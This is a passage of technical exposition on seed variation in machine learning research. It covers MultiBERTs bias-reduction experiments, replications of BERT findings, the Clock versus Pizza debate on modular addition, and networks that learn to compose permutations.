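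Sellam and colleagues used a paired test to compare BERT after one million and two million steps of pretraining, in the five runs with intermediate checkpoints. Average accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7% to 84.4% (p < 0.001). The gain on RTE, another inference task, was larger, from 64.4% to 65.5%, but not significant (p = 0.141). RTE results are much noisier. Even two fine-tunes of the same pretrained model agree on only 74% of the answers. The p-value for MNLI relies on a large-sample approximation, though. With five pairs, a one-sided test that used only the direction of each change could not give a p-value below 1/32, or about 0.03.

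### Swapping pronouns to reduce gender bias

The main example is a retraining contrast using *counterfactual data augmentation*, which randomly swaps gendered pronouns in the training text, so that "he" becomes "she" in some sentences and vice versa. The aim is to weaken the association between pronouns and words such as "doctor" and "nurse".

Sellam and colleagues measured the result with *coreference resolution*, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. In a sentence like "The doctor told the visitor that she would be late", a biased system might link "she" to the visitor because it associates doctors with men. The test, Winogender, has 720 sentences that cover 60 occupations with male, female and neutral pronouns. For each pretrained model, they froze the weights, trained five small coreference networks on top, and calculated a bias score for every occupation. They then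 correlated these scores with official US figures on the share of men and women in each job. A correlation of 0 means the scores have no linear relation to those figures, and 1 means a perfect linear relation. The correlation doesn't measure how large the biases are.

Accuracy barely varied between the 25 unmodified models, averaging 62.6% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of this variation came from the coreference networks, but most came from pretraining. The averages of each pretraining seed's five networks had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with only 0.05 when Sellam and colleagues averaged random groups of five networks regardless of seed.

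They first applied the change with little compute, by continuing the pretraining of each model for 50,000 steps on text with swapped pronouns. Each treated model has an untreated partner, so the comparison is paired. The mean correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001, meaning that one of 1,000 resamples showed no reduction). Accuracy hardly changed (62.6% before and 62.3% after, p = 0.210). The correlation fell for most seeds but not all, so a team with one checkpoint could have concluded that the method does nothing.

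This is good evidence that the treatment works, but the treated models trained for 50,000 steps more than their partners, and there was no control group that trained for the extra steps on unaltered text. Random drift during those steps would tend to average out over 25 seeds. The experiment can't rule out that longer training itself caused the drop, but this seems unlikely because the drop is so large and the extra steps are only 2.5% of the original training.

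### Continued pretraining against full retraining

Using the altered text from the first step of pretraining might work even better than the short treatment, but it would take 40 times as many steps for anyone who already has a trained model. Sellam and colleagues pretrained another 25 models entirely on text with swapped pronouns and compared them with the 25 that had received only the short treatment. This comparison is unpaired because the new models share no checkpoints with the old ones.

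Full retraining gave a mean correlation of 0.192, against 0.256 for continued pretraining. (The second figure differs slightly from the 0.261 above, presumably because both come from random resamples.) The further drop of 0.064 was not significant, with p = 0.132. Sellam and colleagues then repeated the analysis twice, resampling only one source of uncertainty each time. The last column of the table shows the standard error that each p-value implies if the resampled differences follow a bell curve:

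| What the analysis resamples | Further drop in correlation | p | Implied standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.027 |
| Occupations only | 0.067 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Both | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.057 |

The estimated drop is about the same in every row, but its uncertainty differs. Resampling only the seeds holds the 60 occupations fixed, so p = 0.005 is evidence that full retraining would again reduce bias more with new seeds on the same test. Resampling only the occupations holds the 50 trained models fixed, so p = 0.053 concerns how those particular models would compare on other occupations. A claim that full retraining reduces gender bias more than continued pretraining covers both new models and new occupations, so testing it requires resampling both.

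The choice of occupations contributes more to the implied standard error than the choice of seeds, so even with unlimited pretraining runs the error would stay near 0.041. A bigger set of occupations would help more than another 25 pretrainings and take far less compute. The non-significant result leaves the question open, because the data are compatible with a real further drop of 0.064. The altered pronouns would also not be the only possible cause of a difference, because the full runs masked 20 words per sequence, while the original MultiBERTs masked up to 80.

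*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026) reports a similar reversal in models trained with five seeds on long-term records of people and households. When the analysis averaged the seeds and resampled only the households, the interval for one effect of +0.0037 excluded zero (+0.0004 to +0.0075). Resampling the seeds as well widened the interval to include zero (−0.0031 to +0.0128), and the study reports the effect as null.

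### What single checkpoints would have shown

Averaged over 25 seeds, full retraining works better than continued pretraining, but a team with only one model of each kind would naturally conclude the opposite from the example Sellam and colleagues use to introduce their case. In that example, the team measures a correlation of 0.35 for the ordinary model, 0.25 after continued pretraining and 0.30 after full retraining.

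The standard error for seeds in the table implies that the difference between one fully retrained model and one model with continued pretraining has a standard deviation of about 0.14. If the true difference is 0.07 in favour of full retraining, the fully retrained model would look worse in about 30% of comparisons. Even the large effect of continued pretraining could appear reversed if a team compared a treated model with an unrelated untreated one. With a standard deviation of 0.11 for each model, the treated model would have the higher correlation about 15% of the time.

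A team could also find an effect where there is none. Sellam and colleagues took two of the untreated models, seeds 0 and 1, and trained 25 coreference networks on each. The mean correlations were 0.368 and 0.571. The difference of 0.203 is statistically significant (p = 0.009) and larger than the treatment effect of 0.162. They chose a striking example, since seed 1 stood out from the other four they examined closely. But if the standard deviation across seeds is 0.11, about three in ten pairs of untreated models would differ by at least as much as the treatment effect.

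The test correctly shows that these two models differ. If one of them had been pretrained on altered text, a team might have taken the same p-value as evidence that the alteration caused the difference, even with only one pretraining run for each version of the text.

Something similar happened with models that combine images and text. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) compares several architectures of this kind, and its first pretraining run of one of them, LXMERT, turned out to be the worst. On one retrieval test, that run scored 10 points below LXMERT's average over several seeds, so judging the architecture by its first run alone would have underrated it.

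### Earlier findings on new seeds

Other researchers have since used the MultiBERTs to check results from Google's single model, and some of those results hold up well. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied how one component of BERT changes the influence of each word on the others. They also tested three MultiBERTs and got results similar to those for Google's original.

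Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, used all 25. They asked models to complete sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___" and estimated how strongly simple word statistics in the training text influence the answers. Retraining on altered text would have been too expensive, so they compared closely matched sentences instead, which requires the assumption that no unmeasured factor affects both the statistics and the answers. Each number below estimates, in percentage points, how much a statistic raises the chance that the model gives the corresponding answer:

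| Statistic in the training text | Original BERT | Larger BERT | 25 MultiBERTs: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence appears | 2.95 | 4.14 | 3.73 (1.18) |
| The answer is the most common one with this phrasing | 12.42 | 9.27 | 9.12 (1.16) |
| The answer is the most common one with this subject | 18.54 | 19.81 | 17.83 (0.58) |

The main conclusion still holds. All three statistics influence BERT's answers, and the link between subject and answer matters most. But the original BERT's figure for phrasing is 2.8 standard deviations above the mean of the new runs. The average of the 25 smaller models is almost identical to the larger model's result, so it would be unsafe to infer from the two Google models alone that larger models depend less on phrasing. Some of the gap between the original BERT and the MultiBERTs may come from the MultiBERTs' longer training rather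 than from the seed.

The spread between seeds also helps interpret a model with only one run. Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa, the BERT variant, on BERT's data and found an effect of only 5.83 points for the link between subject and answer. That is 12 points below the MultiBERTs' mean, or about 20 of their standard deviations. Unless RoBERTa varies far more between seeds, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Elazar and colleagues suggest that the cause may be RoBERTa's lack of BERT's second training task, judging whether one sentence follows another, but they did not test this by retraining.

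Findings about individual professions replicate much less well between runs. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) gave BERT sentences such as "___ is a nurse" for 923 professions and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". For each of the five runs with intermediate checkpoints, they averaged each profession's ratio over the second half of training. These averages correlated at only about 0.60 between runs, so the professions that look most biased in one run may look unremarkable in another.

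Tang and Jiang also found that the ratios kept fluctuating long after the loss had levelled off, so the result depends on when training stops as well as on the seed. They conclude that researchers should not treat gender bias as a fixed property of an architecture and its training text. Their measure uses very simple sentences and may not predict bias in practical tasks, but the wide range of correlations on Winogender supports the same conclusion for a task that involves more than filling in a pronoun.

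The collection also lets researchers compare the internals of separately pretrained models. Brown and colleagues had found that early layers were interchangeable when they spliced BERT fine-tunes together, but all of those models started from the same pretrained weights. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, compared all 25 MultiBERTs, which share no weights. For each pair, they trained a reversible network to translate one model's internal representation of a sentence into the other's, then measured the remaining distance. It was about 0.02 in each of the first six layers and rose to more than 0.06 in the deepest. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the early layers were still similar, but the distance in the deep layers reached 0.12.

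So the early layers of separately pretrained models resemble one another, but only after translation. Ren and colleagues fed the translated final-layer output of one fine-tuned model into the classifier of another. With their reversible network as the translator, the classifier got 76% of MNLI pairs right on average, compared with 37% for a linear translation and about 33% for guessing. The models evidently encode much of the same information in different forms, but a successful translation does not show whether they computed it in the same way.

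## Two algorithms for modular addition

In networks much smaller than BERT, researchers can work out the computation step by step. The task they have studied most closely is *modular addition*. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to p − 1 for a fixed p, and has to output (a + b) mod p, the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a clock face, for example, p is 12 and 10 + 3 makes 1. There are only p² possible inputs, so researchers can check the output for every one. Many trained networks get them all right, but researchers disagree about whether these networks use different algorithms or a single one.

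### The Clock adds angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm inside a one-layer *transformer*, a much smaller relative of BERT, trained with p = 113. Its *attention* mechanism combines information from the two input numbers, and a block of neurons called an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) processes the result. Each neuron applies a *ReLU*, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

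The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorized these, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump, called *grokking*, happened consistently across five seeds.

The network stores a list of learned values for each number, its *embedding*. Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings arrange the numbers around circles. On a circle with *frequency* k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). The network multiplies the coordinates of a and b to get those of their sum:

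cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c a score, called a *logit*, of

cos(w(a + b − c)).

This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct, and the network outputs the candidate with the highest logit. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this procedure the *Clock*.

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the nearest wrong answers. When p = 113 and k = 1, it scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the logits from several frequencies. Each frequency places different wrong answers next to the right one, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

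The Clock formula with these five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Replacing the logits with the formula's values lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This detailed analysis covers one network, but Nanda and colleagues report broadly similar results for other depths, primes and amounts of training data.

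### The Pizza averages points

Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks with p = 59 on 80% of the pairs. Their Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. In Model A, they held the attention constant, so that it could add the embeddings of a and b but not multiply them. The Clock requires multiplication, yet Model A also got every answer right. They call its algorithm the *Pizza*:

1. Place a and b on a circle, as in the Clock.
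2. Average the two points. Their midpoint is cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).
3. Double the midpoint's angle, which gives |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × (cos(w(a + b)), sin(w(a + b))).
4. Compare the result with the position of each candidate c. The logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

Doubling the angle doesn't require multiplying a by b. The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Trained networks use more neurons and approximate cos 2t more closely. In one network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed weight by weight, 44 intermediate values contributed to a single doubled coordinate. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for every input, which doesn't explain how the neurons produce it. The paper explains the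 doubling as numerical integration by the MLP, with many neurons each contributing a small part of the total.

A clock face with p = 12 and k = 1 shows how the two algorithms differ. The pairs (3, 5) and (1, 7) both sum to 8, and the Clock gives the answer 8 a logit of cos 0 = 1 for both. In the Pizza, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies in the direction of 4 o'clock, and doubling 4 gives 8. The midpoint is 0.87 of the way from the centre to the rim, so the logit for 8 is 0.87. But 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which has no direction, and every candidate answer, including 8, gets a logit of 0.

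When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some pairs come close. Model A avoids this problem by using three main circles, of frequencies 3, 17 and 44, since pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually far from opposite on another. For two numbers 10 apart, the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is only 0.03 at frequency 3, but 0.93 at frequency 17 and 0.13 at frequency 44.

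### Measuring which algorithm a network uses

Zhong and colleagues devised two measures so that they could classify many networks automatically. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. Let Q_abc be the logit for candidate c, and E_a and E_b the embeddings of the inputs. The measure is the average, over a random sample of 100 combinations of a, b and c, of the cosine similarity between

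∂Q_abc/∂E_a and ∂Q_abc/∂E_b.

The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so it responds identically to changes in either one, and the measure is 1. For an exact Clock with one frequency, the similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages 0 over all pairs.

*Distance irrelevance* uses only the logits of the correct answers. It groups them by the difference a − b, then divides the average standard deviation within a group by the standard deviation of all the correct logits. An exact Pizza scores 0, because its correct logits depend only on a − b. The measure is undefined for an exact Clock, whose correct logits are all equal, making the ratio 0/0. In a real network that resembles the Clock, the score therefore depends on how the network departs from the formula.

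| | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (trainable attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

A separate test, *circle isolation*, keeps only the two embedding coordinates that form one circle. With only one circle, Model A got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected for the Pizza algorithm. Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. On Model A's isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

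All this is strong evidence that Model A uses the Pizza. The evidence that Model B uses the Clock is weaker. Model B's gradient symmetricity of 33% is well above the 0 expected from an exact Clock. Its distance irrelevance also means that dependence on a − b could account for up to 28% of the variance in its correct logits.

### What the architecture determines and what the seed determines

To find out when each algorithm appears, Zhong and colleagues blended the two architectures. They introduced an *attention rate* α and replaced each attention matrix M with

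αM + (1 − α)J,

where every entry of J is 1. At α = 0 this gives Model A's constant attention, and at α = 1 it gives ordinary attention. They trained one-layer transformers with randomly chosen attention rates, first at a width of 128 and then at widths from 32 to 512. (The width is the number of values in an embedding.)

Networks with circular embeddings mostly used the Pizza when their attention rate was low and the Clock when it was high. The boundary was almost a straight line in attention rate and width, and wider networks needed a higher attention rate to end up with the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because extra width strengthens the linear layers, while each attention weight remains a single number.

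So the architecture, not the seed, causes most of the difference between Clock and Pizza. Model A was very unlikely to score low on gradient symmetricity, because its attention adds the two embeddings and only a residual connection treats them differently. How the inputs enter a network matters even without attention. When Zhong and colleagues fed the two embeddings into a simple network side by side instead of adding them, its distance irrelevance was usually very high.

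The seed's effect is harder to judge from this experiment, because almost every run had its own attention rate and many had their own width. Two runs with nearly the same settings can learn different algorithms, but one run per setting doesn't show how often each algorithm appears at that setting. Zhong and colleagues do report that, at full attention and a width of 1,024, they obtained a Pizza after several tries, with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. The earlier tries presumably turned out differently, but Zhong and colleagues don't say how many there were or what those networks learned.

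Most of the networks had neither Clock nor Pizza in a recognizable form. The distinction between the two applies only to networks with circular embeddings, which made up 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs. With two, three and four layers, the figures were 10%, 12% and 6%. The other networks had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of those networks for later work.

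The cut-off may exaggerate the variety. Zhong and colleagues took the first four principal components of the embeddings, which are the directions in which they vary most, and calculated how much of each one a single frequency accounts for. They called a network circular only if the average was at least 99.5%. If a network has two circles of nearly equal size, a principal component can mix their coordinates, and the network would then fail the test despite having both circles.

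Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, call the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, including the work of Zhong and colleagues. They show mathematically why training should spread the numbers evenly around a circle, but they start from output weights that already lie in a plane. Their theory does not explain the two-thirds of one-layer runs that failed the test for circles.

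### One template for all the networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow the same general plan. The plan is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose that p is 91, or 7 × 13, and that the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on meet the first condition, and 10, 23, 36 and so on meet the second. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10. Mathematicians call each list a *coset*.

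A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, so the numbers modulo 59 have no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues instead define *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. With p = 59 and frequency 3, the nearest numbers to 0 on the circle are 39 and 20. With frequency 17, they are 52 and 7. If one neuron narrows the answer to 39, 0 or 20 and another narrows it to 52, 0 or 7, the answer must be 0. Real neurons respond to a wider arc, most strongly near its centre, so a network needs several frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from the rest.

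They calculate how many are enough. If a network adds up m randomly chosen frequencies, then with probability at least ρ the correct logit exceeds every other by more than δm, provided that

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

With p = 59, a probability of 95% and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. Because the number required grows with the logarithm of p, a modulus ten times larger needs only two more. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli.

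McCracken and colleagues tested the account on simple MLPs and on transformers with one to four layers, using the transformer architectures of Zhong and colleagues. In the first layer, simple waves fitted nearly all the neurons well. For many training settings, replacing the neurons' values with the fitted waves did not lower the network's accuracy. When p was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. These tests use the neurons rather than the principal components of the embeddings, so some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues excluded as non-circular might pass.

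The template leaves the details open. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of connections, which remains the same algorithm when programmers write it with different data structures. In their account, Clock and Pizza can be different ways of carrying out the same template. This unifies the earlier findings without contradicting them, but the template is so broad that almost any network whose neurons respond to waves of several frequencies would fit it.

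### Does the Clock exist?

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that transformers with constant attention and those with trainable attention form the same internal representation, and that the Clock does not arise in practice.

Their argument starts from the *simple neuron*. Before the ReLU, such a neuron has the value

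cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R),

where the *phases* φ_L and φ_R shift the two waves. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues take all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and consider what shape their combined values form over all the inputs. They prove that, under certain conditions on how the phases vary, there are two possibilities:

- If the two phases are equal in every neuron, two numbers determine all the values: cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the sum of the two points, and they fill a disc, as in the Pizza.
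- If the phases vary independently, the values depend on four numbers, cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut, because a and b can each move around a separate circle.

In the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, attention should already have multiplied the coordinates, so every pair should lie on a circle at the angle w(a + b), not on a disc or a torus. A simple neuron only adds a wave in a to a wave in b, so assuming simple neurons nearly rules out the Clock by itself. The theorem mainly determines whether the shape is a disc or a torus. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well the simple-neuron model describes real networks.

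Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the most direct evidence by examining one frequency in each of two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one as a Pizza and one as a Clock. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance in the neurons' values, and the values formed a disc. This is evidence against multiplication by attention in the Clock network, which was supposed to show it.

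They also trained 703 networks of each of four architectures: the two kinds of transformer, an MLP that adds the embeddings and an MLP that receives them side by side. For each neuron, they recorded which pair (a, b) activated it most. A simple neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b. Neurons in both kinds of transformer peaked at or near a = b, while in the MLP with side-by-side inputs the peaks were spread widely. To compare the architectures, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance between two distributions that is 0 when they are identical. They applied it to the peaks and to the two measures devised by Zhong and colleagues (distances are comparable only within a column):

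| Architectures compared | Neurons' peaks | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and trainable attention | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Constant attention and side-by-side MLP | 0.20 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Trainable attention and side-by-side MLP | 0.17 | 1.26 | 1.11 |

The peaks of the two transformers are distributed almost identically. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained 100 seeds per model and identified each shape by counting its holes. A disc has none, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. The first layers of both transformers mostly formed discs, and those of the side-by-side MLP formed tori.

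They conclude that the two transformers are very close by every measure, but gradient symmetricity doesn't support this. On that measure, the distance between the two transformers is 0.77, which is more than half the distance between either transformer and the side-by-side MLP, and they label the difference as extremely strong in their table. They are right that the measure does not classify every network correctly, since the two groups overlap.

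Some of the other evidence is also less independent than it looks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used the peaks because the neurons' values were often too noisy for reliable wave-fitting, but a peak shows a neuron's phases only if the neuron is simple. In the transformers with trainable attention, they also found some neurons with an extra term that depends on a + b, which multiplication would produce. They describe the attention as a weak source of such terms. They also used different training settings from Zhong and colleagues, including much weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so the 703 networks are not repeats of the original experiment.

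A network can have a disc in its first layer and still have low gradient symmetricity. The disc describes how the network responds to its 59 embeddings, while the gradient also depends on how it would respond to slightly altered embeddings that do not correspond to any number. Two networks can therefore form the same disc but have different gradients.

Whether the Clock exists also depends on where its multiplication happens. Zhong and colleagues place it in the attention. Nanda and colleagues say only that the attention and the MLP together compute the products, and *Modular addition without black-boxes* says the MLP multiplies. A disc before the MLP contradicts the version with multiplication in the attention, but not one in which the MLP completes the multiplication.

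The logits of the network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed fit the Clock better than the Pizza. The Clock formula explained 95% of their variance, whereas it would explain about 81% if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly. (The average of |cos| is 2/π and the average of cos² is 1/2, and (2/π)² ÷ 1/2 is 0.81.) A network may thus begin with the Pizza's disc and end with logits close to the Clock's.

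Zhong and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply, and other researchers still use both names. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a study of modular multiplication, lists Clock and Pizza as different solutions but also says that the approximate Chinese Remainder account unified the known algorithms for addition. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026), a study of a network trained to do the same arithmetic in several artificial languages, still describes Nanda and colleagues' network as a Clock.

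### What counts as the same algorithm

The disagreement is partly about definitions, because two networks can count as the same by one paper's standard and different by another's. Zhong and colleagues identify the Pizza algorithm by the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| in the logits rather than by the circuit that produces it. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues use the shape of the neurons' combined values, and McCracken and colleagues use the overall plan.

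How much seeds differ depends on the same choice. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained two-layer transformers with p = 53 and three seeds. He isolated the small part of each network's internal activity that was both necessary and sufficient for the task. All three networks used the same general method, in which adding 1 to an input rotated this activity around circles, but they differed in which frequencies they used and how many. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found that runs also differ in their details on groups other than modular addition.

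An idealized case shows how much the answer can vary. With p = 59 there are 29 distinct frequencies, because frequencies k and 59 − k describe the same circle in opposite directions. Suppose each run picks three of the 29 at random. Multiplying every number by the same factor, modulo 59, preserves all the sums but changes the frequencies. For example, multiplying by 20 turns Model A's frequencies of 3, 17 and 44 into 1, 14 and 5. A researcher could reasonably say that networks differing only in this way use the same algorithm with the numbers relabelled.

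| Two networks count as the same if they use | Distinct kinds | Chance that two runs differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same three frequencies | 3,654 | 99.97% |
| The same three frequencies after relabelling | 126 | 99.2% |
| Any three frequencies | 1 | 0% |

The runs are the same in every row. Real networks may use some frequencies more often than others, and may not always use three, but the contrast would remain.

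In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with p = 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, which compete during training. The one that comes to dominate tends to start out strong and with well-aligned phases. They prove this for a simplified version of training. The initial weights therefore determine each neuron's final frequency, but a network this wide ends up with all 11, so two seeds would give different neurons but the same set of frequencies.

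Training length may also affect how much the frequencies vary between seeds. When Schiffman trained his networks for ten times as long with weight decay, they kept adding frequencies until they approached the maximum of 26. Runs that use nearly every frequency must use mostly the same ones, so their frequencies should vary less between seeds. When he switched weight decay off after grokking, the networks kept their smaller sets. Long training with weight decay does not always add so many frequencies, since the network of Nanda and colleagues trained this way for 40,000 epochs and used only five.

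This makes it risky to say that a change in training altered a network's algorithm without saying what counts as a different algorithm. If a researcher retrains a network on different data and compares the exact frequencies, the two networks will almost certainly differ, but so would two networks trained on the same data from different seeds. With a standard as broad as the approximate Chinese Remainder template, the comparison might show no difference even if the new data had changed the network a great deal. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation between seeds by the same standard as the effect of the training change.

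The 703 networks per architecture are a rare case with enough runs to compare the effect of an architectural change with the variation between runs. Among the networks with trainable attention, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance both ranged widely despite identical training settings. Making the attention trainable still produced a clear shift in gradient symmetricity relative to that spread, but it changed the location of the neurons' peaks very little.

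## Fifty networks that learn to compose permutations

Modular addition is one of a family of tasks in which a network combines two members of a *group*. Roughly, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member. One member changes nothing when combined with any other, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on seven groups. For one of these, the permutations of five objects, they trained 50 networks that differed only in their seed. They concluded that all the networks use the same general algorithm, but that the seed affects which version each one learns. Other researchers then analyzed networks trained on the same task and described what looked like a different algorithm.

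### Writing permutations as matrices

A permutation rearranges five objects among five places, and there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to do this. The composition ab means applying b first and then a, and the result is also one of the 120 permutations. The order matters. For example, swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order.

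The network receives a and b and outputs a logit for each of the 120 candidate answers c. Chughtai and colleagues trained on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs for 250,000 epochs. Their main architecture was an MLP with 128 neurons and a separate embedding for each input. Like networks trained on modular addition, these networks consistently memorized the training pairs first and generalized to the rest much later, a pattern called grokking.

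A *representation* assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every permutation a, so that multiplying the matrices matches composing the permutations: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The obvious choice is a 5 × 5 grid of zeros with a single 1 in each row and column, which rearranges a list of five numbers the way the permutation rearranges objects. Every such matrix leaves a list of five equal numbers unchanged. Removing that direction gives the four-dimensional *standard* representation, which nobody can break down any further. Mathematicians call such representations *irreducible*, and this group has seven of them. The *trivial* one assigns the number 1 to everything, so it is no help with the task. These are the other six:

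- *sign* (one dimension), which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others
- *standard* (four dimensions)
- *standard-sign* (four dimensions), the standard matrix multiplied by the sign
- *5d-a* and *5d-b* (five dimensions each)
- *6d* (six dimensions)

### The proposed algorithm

Chughtai and colleagues propose that the networks work as follows:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the embeddings.
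2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply by ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c, and add up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum is the *trace*, and the logit is tr ρ(abc⁻¹).

If c is the right answer, abc⁻¹ moves nothing, so its matrix is the identity and the trace reaches its maximum. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of objects left in place minus 1, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer that is wrong by one swap scores 2. In the sign representation, the right answer scores 1, but so do 59 wrong ones, so this representation is useful only in combination with another. A network can use several representations and add up their logits. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices rotate a circle.

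The detailed evidence comes from one network, which used the sign and standard representations. Their traces explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the standard representation's component of ρ(ab) from the neurons raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

The evidence for the multiplication step is weaker. In the neurons that used the standard representation, ρ(ab) explained only 11.3% of the variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately explained 76.7%. The paper shows exactly how ReLU neurons can multiply two signs, but not how they multiply larger matrices.

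### What changed with the seed

The paper calls a representation *key* to a network if its traces correlate with the logits at more than 0.005. This threshold is low, so the counts include representations that contribute very little. Across the 50 runs, sign and standard were the most common. Standard-sign, 5d-a and 5d-b were less common, at about equal rates. No run learned 6d, so its true frequency is below about 6% at 95% confidence. Most networks had two key representations, typically sign and standard, but some had more.

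Chughtai and colleagues also list individual results for four seeds of the MLP and four of a one-layer transformer, with the key representations in the order in which each network learned them:

| Seed | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | sign, standard-sign, standard, 5d-a | sign, standard-sign |
| 2 | sign, standard | sign, standard-sign |
| 3 | sign, standard, 5d-b | sign, standard |
| 4 | sign, standard | sign, standard |

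In all eight runs, the network learned the sign representation first. In the network analyzed in detail, sign appeared around epoch 250 and the standard representation only around epoch 50,000. The seed can also change the course of training. In one run, the test loss fell, levelled off while the network learned 5d-b, and then fell again.

Transformers learned fewer representations than MLPs. The difference is small for permutations of five objects but much larger for most of the other groups. These are the average numbers of key representations over four seeds, calculated from the published lists, with the range in brackets:

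| Group | MLP | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 12.3 (10–15) | 3.5 (3–4) |
| Addition modulo 118 | 11.8 (11–12) | 4.0 (3–5) |
| Symmetries of a 59-sided polygon | 10.5 (9–12) | 3.8 (3–5) |
| Symmetries of a 61-sided polygon | 12.3 (11–15) | 5.0 (3–9) |
| Permutations of five objects | 2.8 (2–4) | 2.0 (2–2) |
| Permutations of six objects | 4.0 (3–5) | 1.8 (1–2) |
| Even permutations of five objects | 3.3 (3–4) | 2.0 (1–3) |

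The ranges do not overlap in five of the seven groups, so the seed is a poor explanation for the difference. Attention may not be the cause either, because the transformers also had four times as many neurons and used a single embedding for both inputs.

### Why simple representations did not always win

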